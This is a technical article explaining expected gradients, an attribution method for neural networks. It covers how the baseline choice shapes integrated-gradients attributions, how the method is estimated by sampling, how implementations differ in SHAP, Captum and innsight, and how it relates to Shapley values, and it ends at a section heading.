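# Expected gradients: attributing a model's output against a distribution of baselines

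## Attribution against a baseline, and why one baseline is often not enough

Expected gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network or any other differentiable model. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek et al., 2019) introduced it as an extension of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compares the input with one reference input, called the baseline, while expected gradients averages this comparison over many baselines drawn from a distribution.

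Both methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a number for its share in the model's output on one input. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 30% risk of dying, and the attribution for age is 12 percentage points. That number has no meaning without a starting point to compare against. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sum up the issue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as "Compared to what?", and the central claim of their survey is that every attribution method rests on assumptions of this sort.

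Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the situation without the supposed cause. In cooperative game theory, from which these methods borrow, a player can stay out of a coalition and the game still has a value. But a typical image classifier accepts only complete images, so some value has to stand in for an absent pixel. Researchers call this the problem of missingness. The baseline is a complete input that represents all the features being absent at once.

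### The integrated gradients formula

Write $f$ for the model's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The integrated gradients attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, where $\alpha = 0$, to the input, where $\alpha = 1$. The partial derivative at each point measures how fast the output changes with feature $i$, and the integral averages that slope over the line. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. Multiplying the average slope by this change gives an attribution in units of the output.

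A one-variable function from Sundararajan and colleagues' paper shows why the gradient must be averaged along the path from baseline to input. Take $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. The gradient at the input is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give $x$ no credit, although the output has gone from 0 to 1. This problem, called saturation, is common in neural networks, where once the evidence for a class is strong enough, a little more of it doesn't change the output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

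On a real network the integral has no closed form, so software approximates it with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. Each point requires one gradient call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

Later sections rely on five properties of integrated gradients:

- Completeness: the attributions of all features sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
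- Zero for ignored features: a feature on which $f$ does not depend gets an attribution of 0.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that $f$ treats interchangeably get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output on every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides are built.

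Completeness is also a numerical check. If the attributions sum to a value far from $f(x) - f(x')$, the approximation needs more points on the line between $x'$ and $x$. But all five properties hold for any baseline, so they justify the formula without helping to choose $x'$.

### How the baseline changes the answer

In the example above, changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 halves the attribution, and changing it to 1 makes the attribution zero. Both results are correct, because the output differs less from its value at 0.5 and not at all from its value at 1. With more than one feature, the effect of changing the baseline is harder to predict.

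Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as a breakdown of the output itself. But different baselines can meet this condition and give different attributions. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the first feature is smaller all along the path, so it receives the whole output of 1. With the baseline $(2, 0)$, the second feature is smaller for the first half of the path, and the attributions are −0.5 and 1.5. Both baselines have an output of zero and both sets of attributions sum to 1, but the larger attribution goes to a different feature in each case, and the first feature's attribution changes sign.

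Under the same paper's criteria, a baseline should have a low score and also carry no signal. The paper illustrates the second requirement with an adversarial example, a picture of a microscope altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. Used as a baseline, this picture would pass the score test but leave traces of the microscope in the attribution. For object recognition, the paper therefore uses a black image. For text, it replaces each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with a vector of zeros. No real word corresponds to that vector, but the paper justifies the choice on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance.

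### Features that equal their baseline value

With any fixed baseline, a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, however heavily the model relies on it, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale that an image classifier labels correctly. Integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

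In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. Explaining the model's prediction of danger against a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0, because the patient's value equals the baseline value.

Suppose a model's risk score is the sum of two parts: 0.6 if blood sugar is 0 (and nothing if it is normal), plus 0.1 for the patient's age. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 scores 0.7. The all-zero baseline also has a blood sugar of 0, so it scores 0.6. The attributions must sum to the difference, 0.1, and all of it goes to age. Completeness holds exactly, so the usual numerical check doesn't reveal the problem. A patient of the same age with normal blood sugar scores 0.1. Against the same baseline, blood sugar gets −0.6 and age gets 0.1, so the explanation is mostly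 about the patient not having a fatally low blood sugar. This happens even though no feature equals its baseline value. Zero is a bad stand-in for "unknown" here because the model treats it as a real blood sugar level that raises risk.

Zero attribution can be the intended result for a feature at its baseline value. If the baseline stands for absence, an explanation should not credit that feature. Sturmfels and colleagues grant this point, but whether it applies depends on the data. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses all zeros as the reference for handwritten digits, where a zero pixel is blank background. In a photograph, a black pixel may well be part of the whale, so a zero value does not necessarily mean absence.

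The defect also affects pixels that are dark but not fully black. Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a dark grey pixel gets a smaller attribution than a white pixel with the same average slope. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) says that integrated gradients with a black baseline underestimates darker pixels generally.

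More sophisticated single baselines have their own problems. Sturmfels and colleagues try the valid image that is farthest from the input at every pixel. No pixel can then match its baseline, but the image is close to a negative of the input and so carries a lot of information about it, when a baseline is supposed to represent absence. A blurred copy of the input represents missing information more naturally, but it biases attributions toward edges and fine texture, because blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth regions. An image of random noise has no systematic bias, but some of its pixels will be close to the input's by chance, so the attribution map has near-zero values in arbitrary places.

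Researchers are also still looking for better single baselines. In medical work, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a generated counterfactual as the baseline, which is a plausible healthy version of the case being examined.

### How much the choice moves a benchmark score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of the baseline while holding everything else fixed. Their method changes the path from baseline to input so that coarse structure appears before fine detail. To test its robustness, they ran it alongside ordinary integrated gradients and guided integrated gradients, which also modifies the path, on 500 ImageNet samples with the ResNet18 classifier. They ran each method with three baselines: a black image, an image filled with the mean value of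 each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input.

The scores use DiffID, a metric introduced by Yang and colleagues that combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to an uninformative image, starting with those of highest attribution, and measures the model's confidence in the class. If the attribution ranks the important pixels first, confidence rises early and the insertion score is high. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in the same order, so a good attribution makes confidence fall early and the deletion score is low. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. A long-standing criticism of such tests is that a half-erased image resembles nothing in the training data, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. Because both tests use such images, the subtraction should cancel part of the distortion.

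| Method | Black image | Mean image | Blurred input | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

Ordinary integrated gradients nearly doubles its score when a blurred image replaces the black one. The table supports Kim and colleagues' claim that their path is robust to the baseline, but it also shows how much of a method's apparent quality can come from the default baseline. The spectral method scores 0.19 higher than the ordinary one with a black image, but only 0.01 higher with a blurred image, where ordinary integrated gradients also overtakes the guided variant. Each of the three methods has a different best baseline.

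The 0.30 is weak evidence for blurring in particular, because the metric needs a baseline too. A test that removes a pixel must put something in its place, and a blurred baseline may do well partly because it suits what the test puts there. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it did especially well when their test removed pixels by blurring them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies this problem in insertion and deletion tests, points out that a black or grey patch looks empty to a person but still carries information for a network, and that what counts as empty depends on the model and its training data. The spread from 0.16 to 0.30 is much better evidence that the three baselines rank the pixels differently, at least for this network.

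### Averaging over references before 2019

If each baseline misses different features, an obvious remedy is to average the attributions from several baselines. The early work on integrated gradients did not do this. Its forerunner, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), by the same three researchers, examines gradients as an image's pixel intensities scale up from zero, which amounts to using a single black baseline. The 2017 integrated gradients paper mentions a noise image as an alternative, but it always uses one baseline at a time.

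In the same year, Shrikumar and colleagues did average scores over several references. Their method, DeepLIFT, passes the difference between the input and a reference backwards through the network, layer by layer, and its scores also satisfy completeness. They advise choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and say that several references may work better than one. For networks that classify DNA sequences, they generated references by shuffling the letters of each sequence and averaged the scores over the shuffles. A shuffle keeps the number of As, Cs, Gs and Ts but tends to break up the short motifs to which proteins bind, so the averaged scores reflect the arrangement of the letters more than their proportions. In their conclusion, they list how to compute a good reference from the data as an open question.

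Averaging DeepLIFT scores over ten shuffled references is practical because each reference needs one backward pass, for a total of about ten. DeepLIFT gains this speed by giving up implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores. Integrated gradients keeps that property but needs 20 to 300 gradient calls per baseline, so averaging over 100 baselines takes between 2,000 and 30,000 calls to explain one input.

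Computing a separate integral for each baseline may be tolerable for one important prediction. But Erion and colleagues wanted attributions during training, for every example in every pass through the data, so that they could penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. They report that earlier work of this kind had made training up to 30 times slower even with a single baseline, and they judged that the time and memory needed for multiple baselines could be prohibitive. They used expected gradients to estimate the average over baselines by sampling, without computing each integral in full.

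## How expected gradients is defined and computed

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline $x'$ with a probability distribution $D$ over baselines. Erion and colleagues, who posted the method in 2019 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, take $D$ to be the distribution of the training data. The formula works for any distribution that one can sample from. The attribution of feature $i$ is its integrated gradients attribution, averaged over the baselines in $D$:

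$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\, p_D(x')\, dx' ,$$

where $p_D(x')$ is the probability density of the baseline $x'$. Since $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is itself an integral over the path position $\alpha$, this is one integral inside another. Computing it literally means running integrated gradients in full for every baseline, which takes thousands of gradient calls per input.

The way around this cost is to treat the inner integral as an average too. Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the same result as averaging over values of $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two averages then merge into one:

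$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right] .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value over a random baseline and an independent random path position. Estimating it doesn't require evaluating a complete path for any baseline. For example, sampling one random point on each of 200 paths gives a valid estimate and takes 200 gradient calls.

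Other attribution methods can also be averaged over baselines. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls this general approach "expected attribution" and also applies it to DeepLIFT and Shapley values. Integrated gradients is already an average over points on a path, so expected gradients can reduce computation by merging that average with the one over baselines.

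### The algorithm

The user supplies a model with a single output to explain (for a classifier, usually the score of one class), the input $x$, a set of baselines and a number of draws $k$. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Pick a baseline $x'$ at random from the set, and a path position $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Form the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at that point. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all features.
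4. Multiply each feature's derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are $k$ results, and average them feature by feature.

The estimate is unbiased for every $k$, including $k = 1$, so the results of many repeated runs would average out to the true $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$. More draws only reduce the random error. Integrated gradients with evenly spaced points instead gives the same result on every run, but with a systematic error when there are too few points.

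Erion and colleagues use this when they compute attributions during training. They found that a single draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over many examples and training steps. Over one pass through the data, every training example also serves as a baseline. To avoid loading extra data, they take the baselines from the batch the model is already processing, shifting it so that each input is paired with another input as its baseline. Explaining a single prediction needs more draws, because there are no later training steps to average over. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for the attribution maps of individual images in their paper.

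### A worked example

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, uses a model with two features that is simple enough to solve by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 .$$

In the baseline distribution, the two features are independent standard normal variables. For the input $(3, 1)$, the output is $4 + 1 = 5$.

The model is a sum of one part that depends only on $x_1$ and one part that depends only on $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore gives each feature the change in its own part:

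$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - (x'_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_2 - x'_2 .$$

For the input $(3, 1)$ these are $4 - (x'_1 - 1)^2$ and $1 - x'_2$. The average of $(x'_1 - 1)^2$ over the baselines is 2, because the variance of $x'_1$ contributes 1 and the squared distance of its mean from 1 contributes another 1. The average of $x'_2$ is 0. The expected gradients attributions are $4 - 2 = 2$ for the first feature and $1 - 0 = 1$ for the second. They sum to 3, which is the difference between the model's output for this input, 5, and its mean output over the baselines, 2.

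In practice, the algorithm estimates $(2, 1)$ by averaging over random draws of a baseline and a path position. Suppose it draws the baseline $(-1, 0.5)$ and the path position 0.25. The point on the path is $(0, 0.625)$, the gradient there is $(-2, 1)$, and the differences between input and baseline are 4 and 0.5, so this draw contributes $(-8, 0.5)$. With the same baseline and a path position of 0.75, the gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the contribution is $(8, 0.5)$. Averaged over the whole path, this baseline gives $(0, 0.5)$. The first feature's contribution therefore varies with both the baseline and the path position, while the second's varies only with the baseline, because the slope in $x_2$ is 1 everywhere.

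### Averaging attributions is not averaging baselines

Running integrated gradients once from the mean of the baselines takes less computation than expected gradients, but it can give different attributions. In Hentschel's example, the mean input is $(0, 0)$, where the model's output is 1. Integrated gradients from that point gives $(3, 1)$, which sums to $5 - 1 = 4$. The first feature gets 3, whereas expected gradients gives it 2.

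The extra unit arises because the function is curved, so its mean output differs from its output at the mean input. The mean of $(x'_1 - 1)^2$ is 2, but substituting the mean of $x'_1$ gives 1. For any function that curves upwards, the mean output is at least as large as the output at the mean input (Jensen's inequality). Hentschel points out that expected gradients explains how the prediction differs from the prediction for a randomly drawn input, whereas the mean-input baseline explains how it differs from the prediction for the mean input. The mean input may not resemble any real case; the mean of many unrelated photographs, for instance, is a grey blur.

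Expected gradients and the mean-input baseline can give different attributions even when the sums match. Take $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with the same standard normal baselines. The mean output and the output at the mean input are both 0, so the two sets of attributions must have the same sum. At the input $(2, 1)$, that sum is 3, but expected gradients gives $(3, 0)$ and the mean-input baseline gives $(4, -1)$. A user who checked only the sums might wrongly conclude that the mean input can replace the distribution of baselines.

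For a linear model the shortcut is exact. If $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$, the slope in feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big) ,$$

which is also the integrated gradients attribution from the mean input. In a linear model, then, a feature whose value equals the baseline mean gets an attribution of zero, however large its weight. Averaging over photographs lets the black parts of the killer whale receive credit, since most photographs are not black at the same pixels. But it doesn't remove the dependence on a reference point. A feature with an ordinary value can still receive little credit.

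Hentschel also computed attributions for a million inputs drawn from the same distribution as the baselines. With the mean-input baseline, the first feature's attribution averaged 1.00 and the second's 0.00. With expected gradients, both averaged 0.00. This holds for any model, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses the path and flips the sign of every attribution, and both orders are equally likely when the two come from the same distribution. Signed averages over the reference population therefore cannot rank features by importance. Features can be ranked by averaging the absolute values of their attributions, which gave 1.78 for the first feature and 0.80 for the second in this simulation.

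### Which properties carry over

Expected gradients keeps three properties of integrated gradients. Implementation invariance holds because two models with the same outputs have the same gradients. A feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero because its gradient is zero at every point of every path. Linearity holds because taking gradients and averaging are both linear operations.

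Completeness changes in one respect. Averaging the equation for a single baseline over the distribution gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\big] .$$

The attributions therefore explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its mean output over the baselines. This holds exactly for the true average, but only approximately for an estimate from a finite number of draws.

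Erion and colleagues argue that expected gradients also preserves symmetry, because a symmetric function of symmetric functions is symmetric. The argument needs a further condition, since integrated gradients is guaranteed to treat two interchangeable features symmetrically only when their baseline values are equal. A randomly drawn baseline will usually have different values for the two features, so the individual terms of the average are not symmetric.

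A linear model is enough for a counterexample. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baselines whose mean is 0 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The model is symmetric in the two features, and their input values are equal, but expected gradients attributes $1 - 0 = 1$ to the first and $1 - 1 = 0$ to the second.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) state in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the property holds if the two features are exchangeable in the baseline distribution, meaning that swapping their values in every baseline leaves the distribution unchanged. The two features may still receive unequal attributions for a single baseline, but the baseline with their values swapped is equally probable and produces the opposite imbalance, so the imbalances cancel.

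Equal baseline means do not guarantee equal attributions when the model is nonlinear. For $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, if both features have a baseline mean of 0 but their variances are 1 and 4, their attributions are 0 and −3. Attributions can still differ when the two features have identical baseline distributions, if one of them is correlated with a third feature that the model combines with both. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, suppose every feature has a baseline mean of 0 and variance of 1. If the first and third features have a correlation of 0.5 and the second is independent of both, the first feature gets an attribution of 0.25 and the second gets 0.5.

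Random noise that is independent and identically distributed at every pixel satisfies the condition. Real data rarely does, because features such as patients' ages and blood pressures have different distributions, and rescaling both to the same mean and variance does not make them exchangeable. The loss of symmetry is not a defect if the user wants to know why an input scores higher than average. In the linear counterexample, the first feature is one unit above its usual value and the second is at its usual value, so it makes sense to credit only the first. It is a defect if the user wants to know whether the model treats the two features differently, because the user cannot infer this from unequal attributions.

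Lundstrom and colleagues add the guarantee that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never decreases as features move from any baseline towards their values in the input. For example, if a risk score rises with every measurement, a patient whose measurements are all at least as high as those of every baseline patient gets no negative attributions.

Lundstrom and colleagues also correct an argument sometimes used to justify the whole family of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along paths from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero attribution for ignored features. They relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes total cost never falls as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall when an input increases. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample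 to the claim for the paths it was meant to cover, those on which no feature doubles back. They restored the claim by also requiring the sign guarantee. The original properties therefore rule out some methods, but they support any particular method less strongly than the original claim suggested.

### Gaussian baselines and SmoothGrad

One common choice of distribution is random noise centred on the input itself. Each baseline is then $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where every component of $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the definition gives $x - x' = -\varepsilon$ for the difference and $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$ for the point on the path, so

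$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i} \right] .$$

Sturmfels and colleagues derive this formula in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, although they print the factor as $\varepsilon_i$ and so lose the minus sign. They compare it with SmoothGrad, a method that adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. In the variant of SmoothGrad that also multiplies by the noisy input, the attribution is

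$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right] .$$

The formulas differ in two ways. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy input, while expected gradients multiplies it by the negated noise. SmoothGrad also always takes the gradient at the noisy input ($\alpha = 0$), while expected gradients takes it at a random point between the noisy input and the original.

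These differences have large effects. For Hentschel's model at $(3, 1)$ with $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad without the multiplication gives $(4, 1)$, which is also the ordinary gradient at that input. The variant with the multiplication gives $(14, 1)$, and expected gradients gives $(-1, 0)$. The expected gradients attributions sum to −1, as completeness requires, because the output at the input is 5 and the mean output over the noisy copies is 6. Without the minus sign, they would sum to +1. Most of the difference between the methods comes from the factor that multiplies the gradient. If expected gradients also took every gradient at the noisy input, its result would only change from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-2, 0)$.

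The second feature gets zero here because its value equals its baseline mean. When the baselines are centred on the input, this is true of every feature, so a linear model gets zero attributions throughout. For small noise and a smooth model, the attribution of feature $i$ is approximately $-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, which depends on the output's curvature at the input, not its slope. Many image networks are piecewise linear, and if the noise is too small to leave the linear piece that contains the input, every attribution is zero.

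In practice the noise is often large. Sturmfels and colleagues truncate it to the valid range of pixel values, which moves the mean of the baselines away from the input for very bright or very dark pixels. As $\sigma$ grows, the distribution approaches uniform noise over the whole range. They suggest that SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel to stand for its neighbours.

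### SHAP's GradientExplainer and Captum's GradientShap

Two widely used Python libraries implement expected gradients under other names. In SHAP it is GradientExplainer, which works with TensorFlow and PyTorch models, and in Captum, a PyTorch library, it is GradientShap. The R package innsight uses the name ExpectedGradient, and its *Expected Gradients* manual page gives "GradSHAP" as a synonym. All three draw a random baseline and a random path position for each gradient, but their defaults differ.

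| | SHAP | Captum | innsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default draws per input | 200 | 5 | 50 |
| Baselines | Background dataset, required | Set of baselines or a function that generates them, required | Optional; all zeros if the user gives none |
| Optional noise on the input | `local_smoothing`, default 0 | `stdevs`, default 0 | None |
| Optional diagnostic | Variances | Completeness gap for each draw | None |

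By default, SHAP computes forty times as many gradients as Captum for the same model and baselines. None of the defaults guarantees a particular precision, because the error depends on the model and the baselines. Captum's default compares an input with at most five baselines, even if the user has supplied thousands. The user can raise the number of samples with `n_samples` in Captum, `nsamples` in SHAP and `n` in innsight.

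The optional noise comes from SmoothGrad. Captum adds it to the input before choosing a point on the path, so each draw uses a slightly different input. This changes the quantity being estimated. In Hentschel's example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the attributions from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.25, 1)$. Their sum is now the mean output over noisy copies of the input, 5.25, minus the mean output over the baselines, 2. More draws bring the estimate closer to these new values, not the original ones. Setting the noise to zero gives expected gradients as Erion and colleagues define it. `n_samples` still sets the number of draws in that case, because each identical copy of the input gets its own baseline and path position. Captum's description of the setting can mislead because it mentions only generating noisy copies of the input.

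Captum's completeness gap compares the sum of the attributions from one draw with the difference in output between the input and that draw's baseline. For the first draw in the worked example, the attributions sum to −7.5 and the true difference is 0.5, so the gap is −8 even though the software is working correctly. Turning off another Captum setting, `multiply_by_inputs`, removes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. The result is an average gradient, and completeness no longer applies.

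If the user supplies no baselines, innsight uses an all-zero baseline, which reduces the method to integrated gradients estimated at random path positions. By default, innsight also skips the network's last activation function, so for a classifier it usually explains the raw class score rather than the probability. SHAP and Captum explain whatever output the user's model returns. Two packages can therefore give different attributions because they are explaining different outputs, even when their sampling error is negligible.

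SHAP can also attribute the output to values inside a network. Its tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* does this for the input to the seventh layer of an image classifier, running the background images through the earlier layers to get baselines for that layer. The straight path then connects two sets of internal values. This path generally does not correspond to a straight path between two images, so the result is not a coarser version of the pixel attribution.

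The SHAP and Captum documentation both describe the output as an approximation of SHAP values, though how close it is depends on the model. The latest full release in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026. The notes list no changes to GradientExplainer for that version or for the 0.53.0 release candidate. Code written for versions before 0.45.0 can still break, because GradientExplainer now returns a single array for a model with one input and several outputs, with the outputs along the last dimension, instead of a list with one array per output.

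## When expected gradients equals a Shapley value and when it does not

SHAP values are Shapley values computed for a model's features. Expected gradients gives exactly these values for some models, but for others the two would differ even with unlimited samples.

### Shapley values with one baseline and with many

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its players. A set function $v$ gives the earnings $v(S)$ of every possible subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which $v$ changes when that player joins, taken over all orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ players,

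$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big) .$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$.

In a model the features are the players, and $v(S)$ has to be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways of defining this output. They point out that these definitions can lead to very different attributions, even though people justify them all with the theorem that the Shapley value is the only division with certain good properties.

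Two of their definitions matter for expected gradients. Baseline Shapley uses a single baseline $x'$. To compute $v(S)$, it runs the model on a hybrid input that takes the features in $S$ from the input $x$ and all the others from $x'$. With two features, the first one's attribution is

$$\tfrac12\big[f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x_2)\big] ,$$

the average effect of switching it on first and switching it on second. Random-baseline Shapley draws the baseline from a distribution $D$ and sets $v(S)$ to the mean output over the resulting hybrids. Other names for it are marginal and interventional Shapley.

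The formula for $\phi_i$ is linear in $v$, so averaging $v over the baselines and then computing the Shapley value gives the same result as computing a Shapley value for each baseline and averaging those. Random-baseline Shapley is therefore the average of baseline Shapley over $D$. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, use this result to argue that a single comparison with the average input is the wrong way to explain a nonlinear model. Expected gradients is likewise the average of integrated gradients over $D$. Both methods produce attributions that sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, and they differ only in how they divide the difference in output between the input and each baseline among the features.

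### Integrated gradients as an Aumann-Shapley value

The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature, and the hybrids are the other corners. Baseline Shapley follows the edges of the box, because each switch takes one feature from its baseline value to its input value. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, along which all features change together.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect integrated gradients to the Shapley value by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. Adding these players in a random order traces a staircase path from the baseline to the input, and as $m$ grows, these paths concentrate around the straight line between them. If the model is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps converges to its integrated gradients attribution. This limit is the Aumann-Shapley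 value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced for games with infinitely many players, each of negligible weight.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the connection with the function $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input $(5, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 216, which integrated gradients splits into $(180, 36)$ and baseline Shapley into $(170, 46)$. If the first feature is divided into five parts of size 1, these parts and the second feature are interchangeable in the model, so each of the six gets a Shapley value of 36. The five parts together get 180, the same as the first feature gets under integrated gradients.

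Unlike integrated gradients, the Shapley value depends on what the user counts as one feature. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, doubt that the Aumann-Shapley idealisation suits models with few inputs, where a single feature may matter a lot.

### Models on which the two methods agree

Expected gradients equals the random-baseline Shapley value when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its input value changes the output by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whichever features are already present, so this is its baseline Shapley value. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of $f_i$ over the same range and gets the same number. Averaging over the baselines gives $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(x'_i)]$ for both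 methods, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) note in *Partial Order in Chaos*. Hentschel's model $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ is of this type, so the attributions of $(2, 1)$ in the worked example are also its random-baseline Shapley values.

The methods also agree when the model is linear in each feature separately, meaning that the output is a straight-line function of any one feature while the others stay fixed. The product $x_1 x_2$ qualifies, and so does $(x_1 + x_2)x_3$. The proof has three steps:

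1. Because $f$ is a straight line in $x_i$, its slope times $x_i - x'_i$ equals the change in output from switching feature $i$ on, at whatever values the other features have.
2. At path position $\alpha$, every other feature $j$ has the value $(1-\alpha)x'_j + \alpha x_j$. Suppose instead that each of them independently takes its input value $x_j$ with probability $\alpha$ and its baseline value $x'_j$ otherwise. The expected output is the same, because $f$ is linear in each feature. The contribution of feature $i$ at $\alpha$ is therefore its expected effect on joining a random coalition that contains each other feature with probability $\alpha$.
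3. Integrated gradients averages this over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Imagine that every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $\alpha$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $\alpha$. The average over $\alpha$ is thus an average over random orders of arrival, which is the Shapley value.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove the result algebraically for products of features. They expand the product along the path and find that the integral of $\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}$ equals the Shapley weight of a coalition of size $k$.

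Both methods are linear in the model, so they also agree on any sum of the two types. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already shown this for the cost-sharing methods that integrated gradients and baseline Shapley are based on. Such sums include regression models with curved effects of single features and with interaction terms such as $x_1 x_2$ or $x_1 x_2 x_3$, but not models in which a curved effect is multiplied by another feature, as in $x_1^2 x_2$.

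If the two splits are equal for every baseline, their averages are equal for any $D$, however strongly the features are correlated. In the example of $(x_1 + x_2)x_3$ with correlated baselines, the attributions of 0.25 and 0.5 for the first two features are also their random-baseline Shapley values.

### A model on which they disagree

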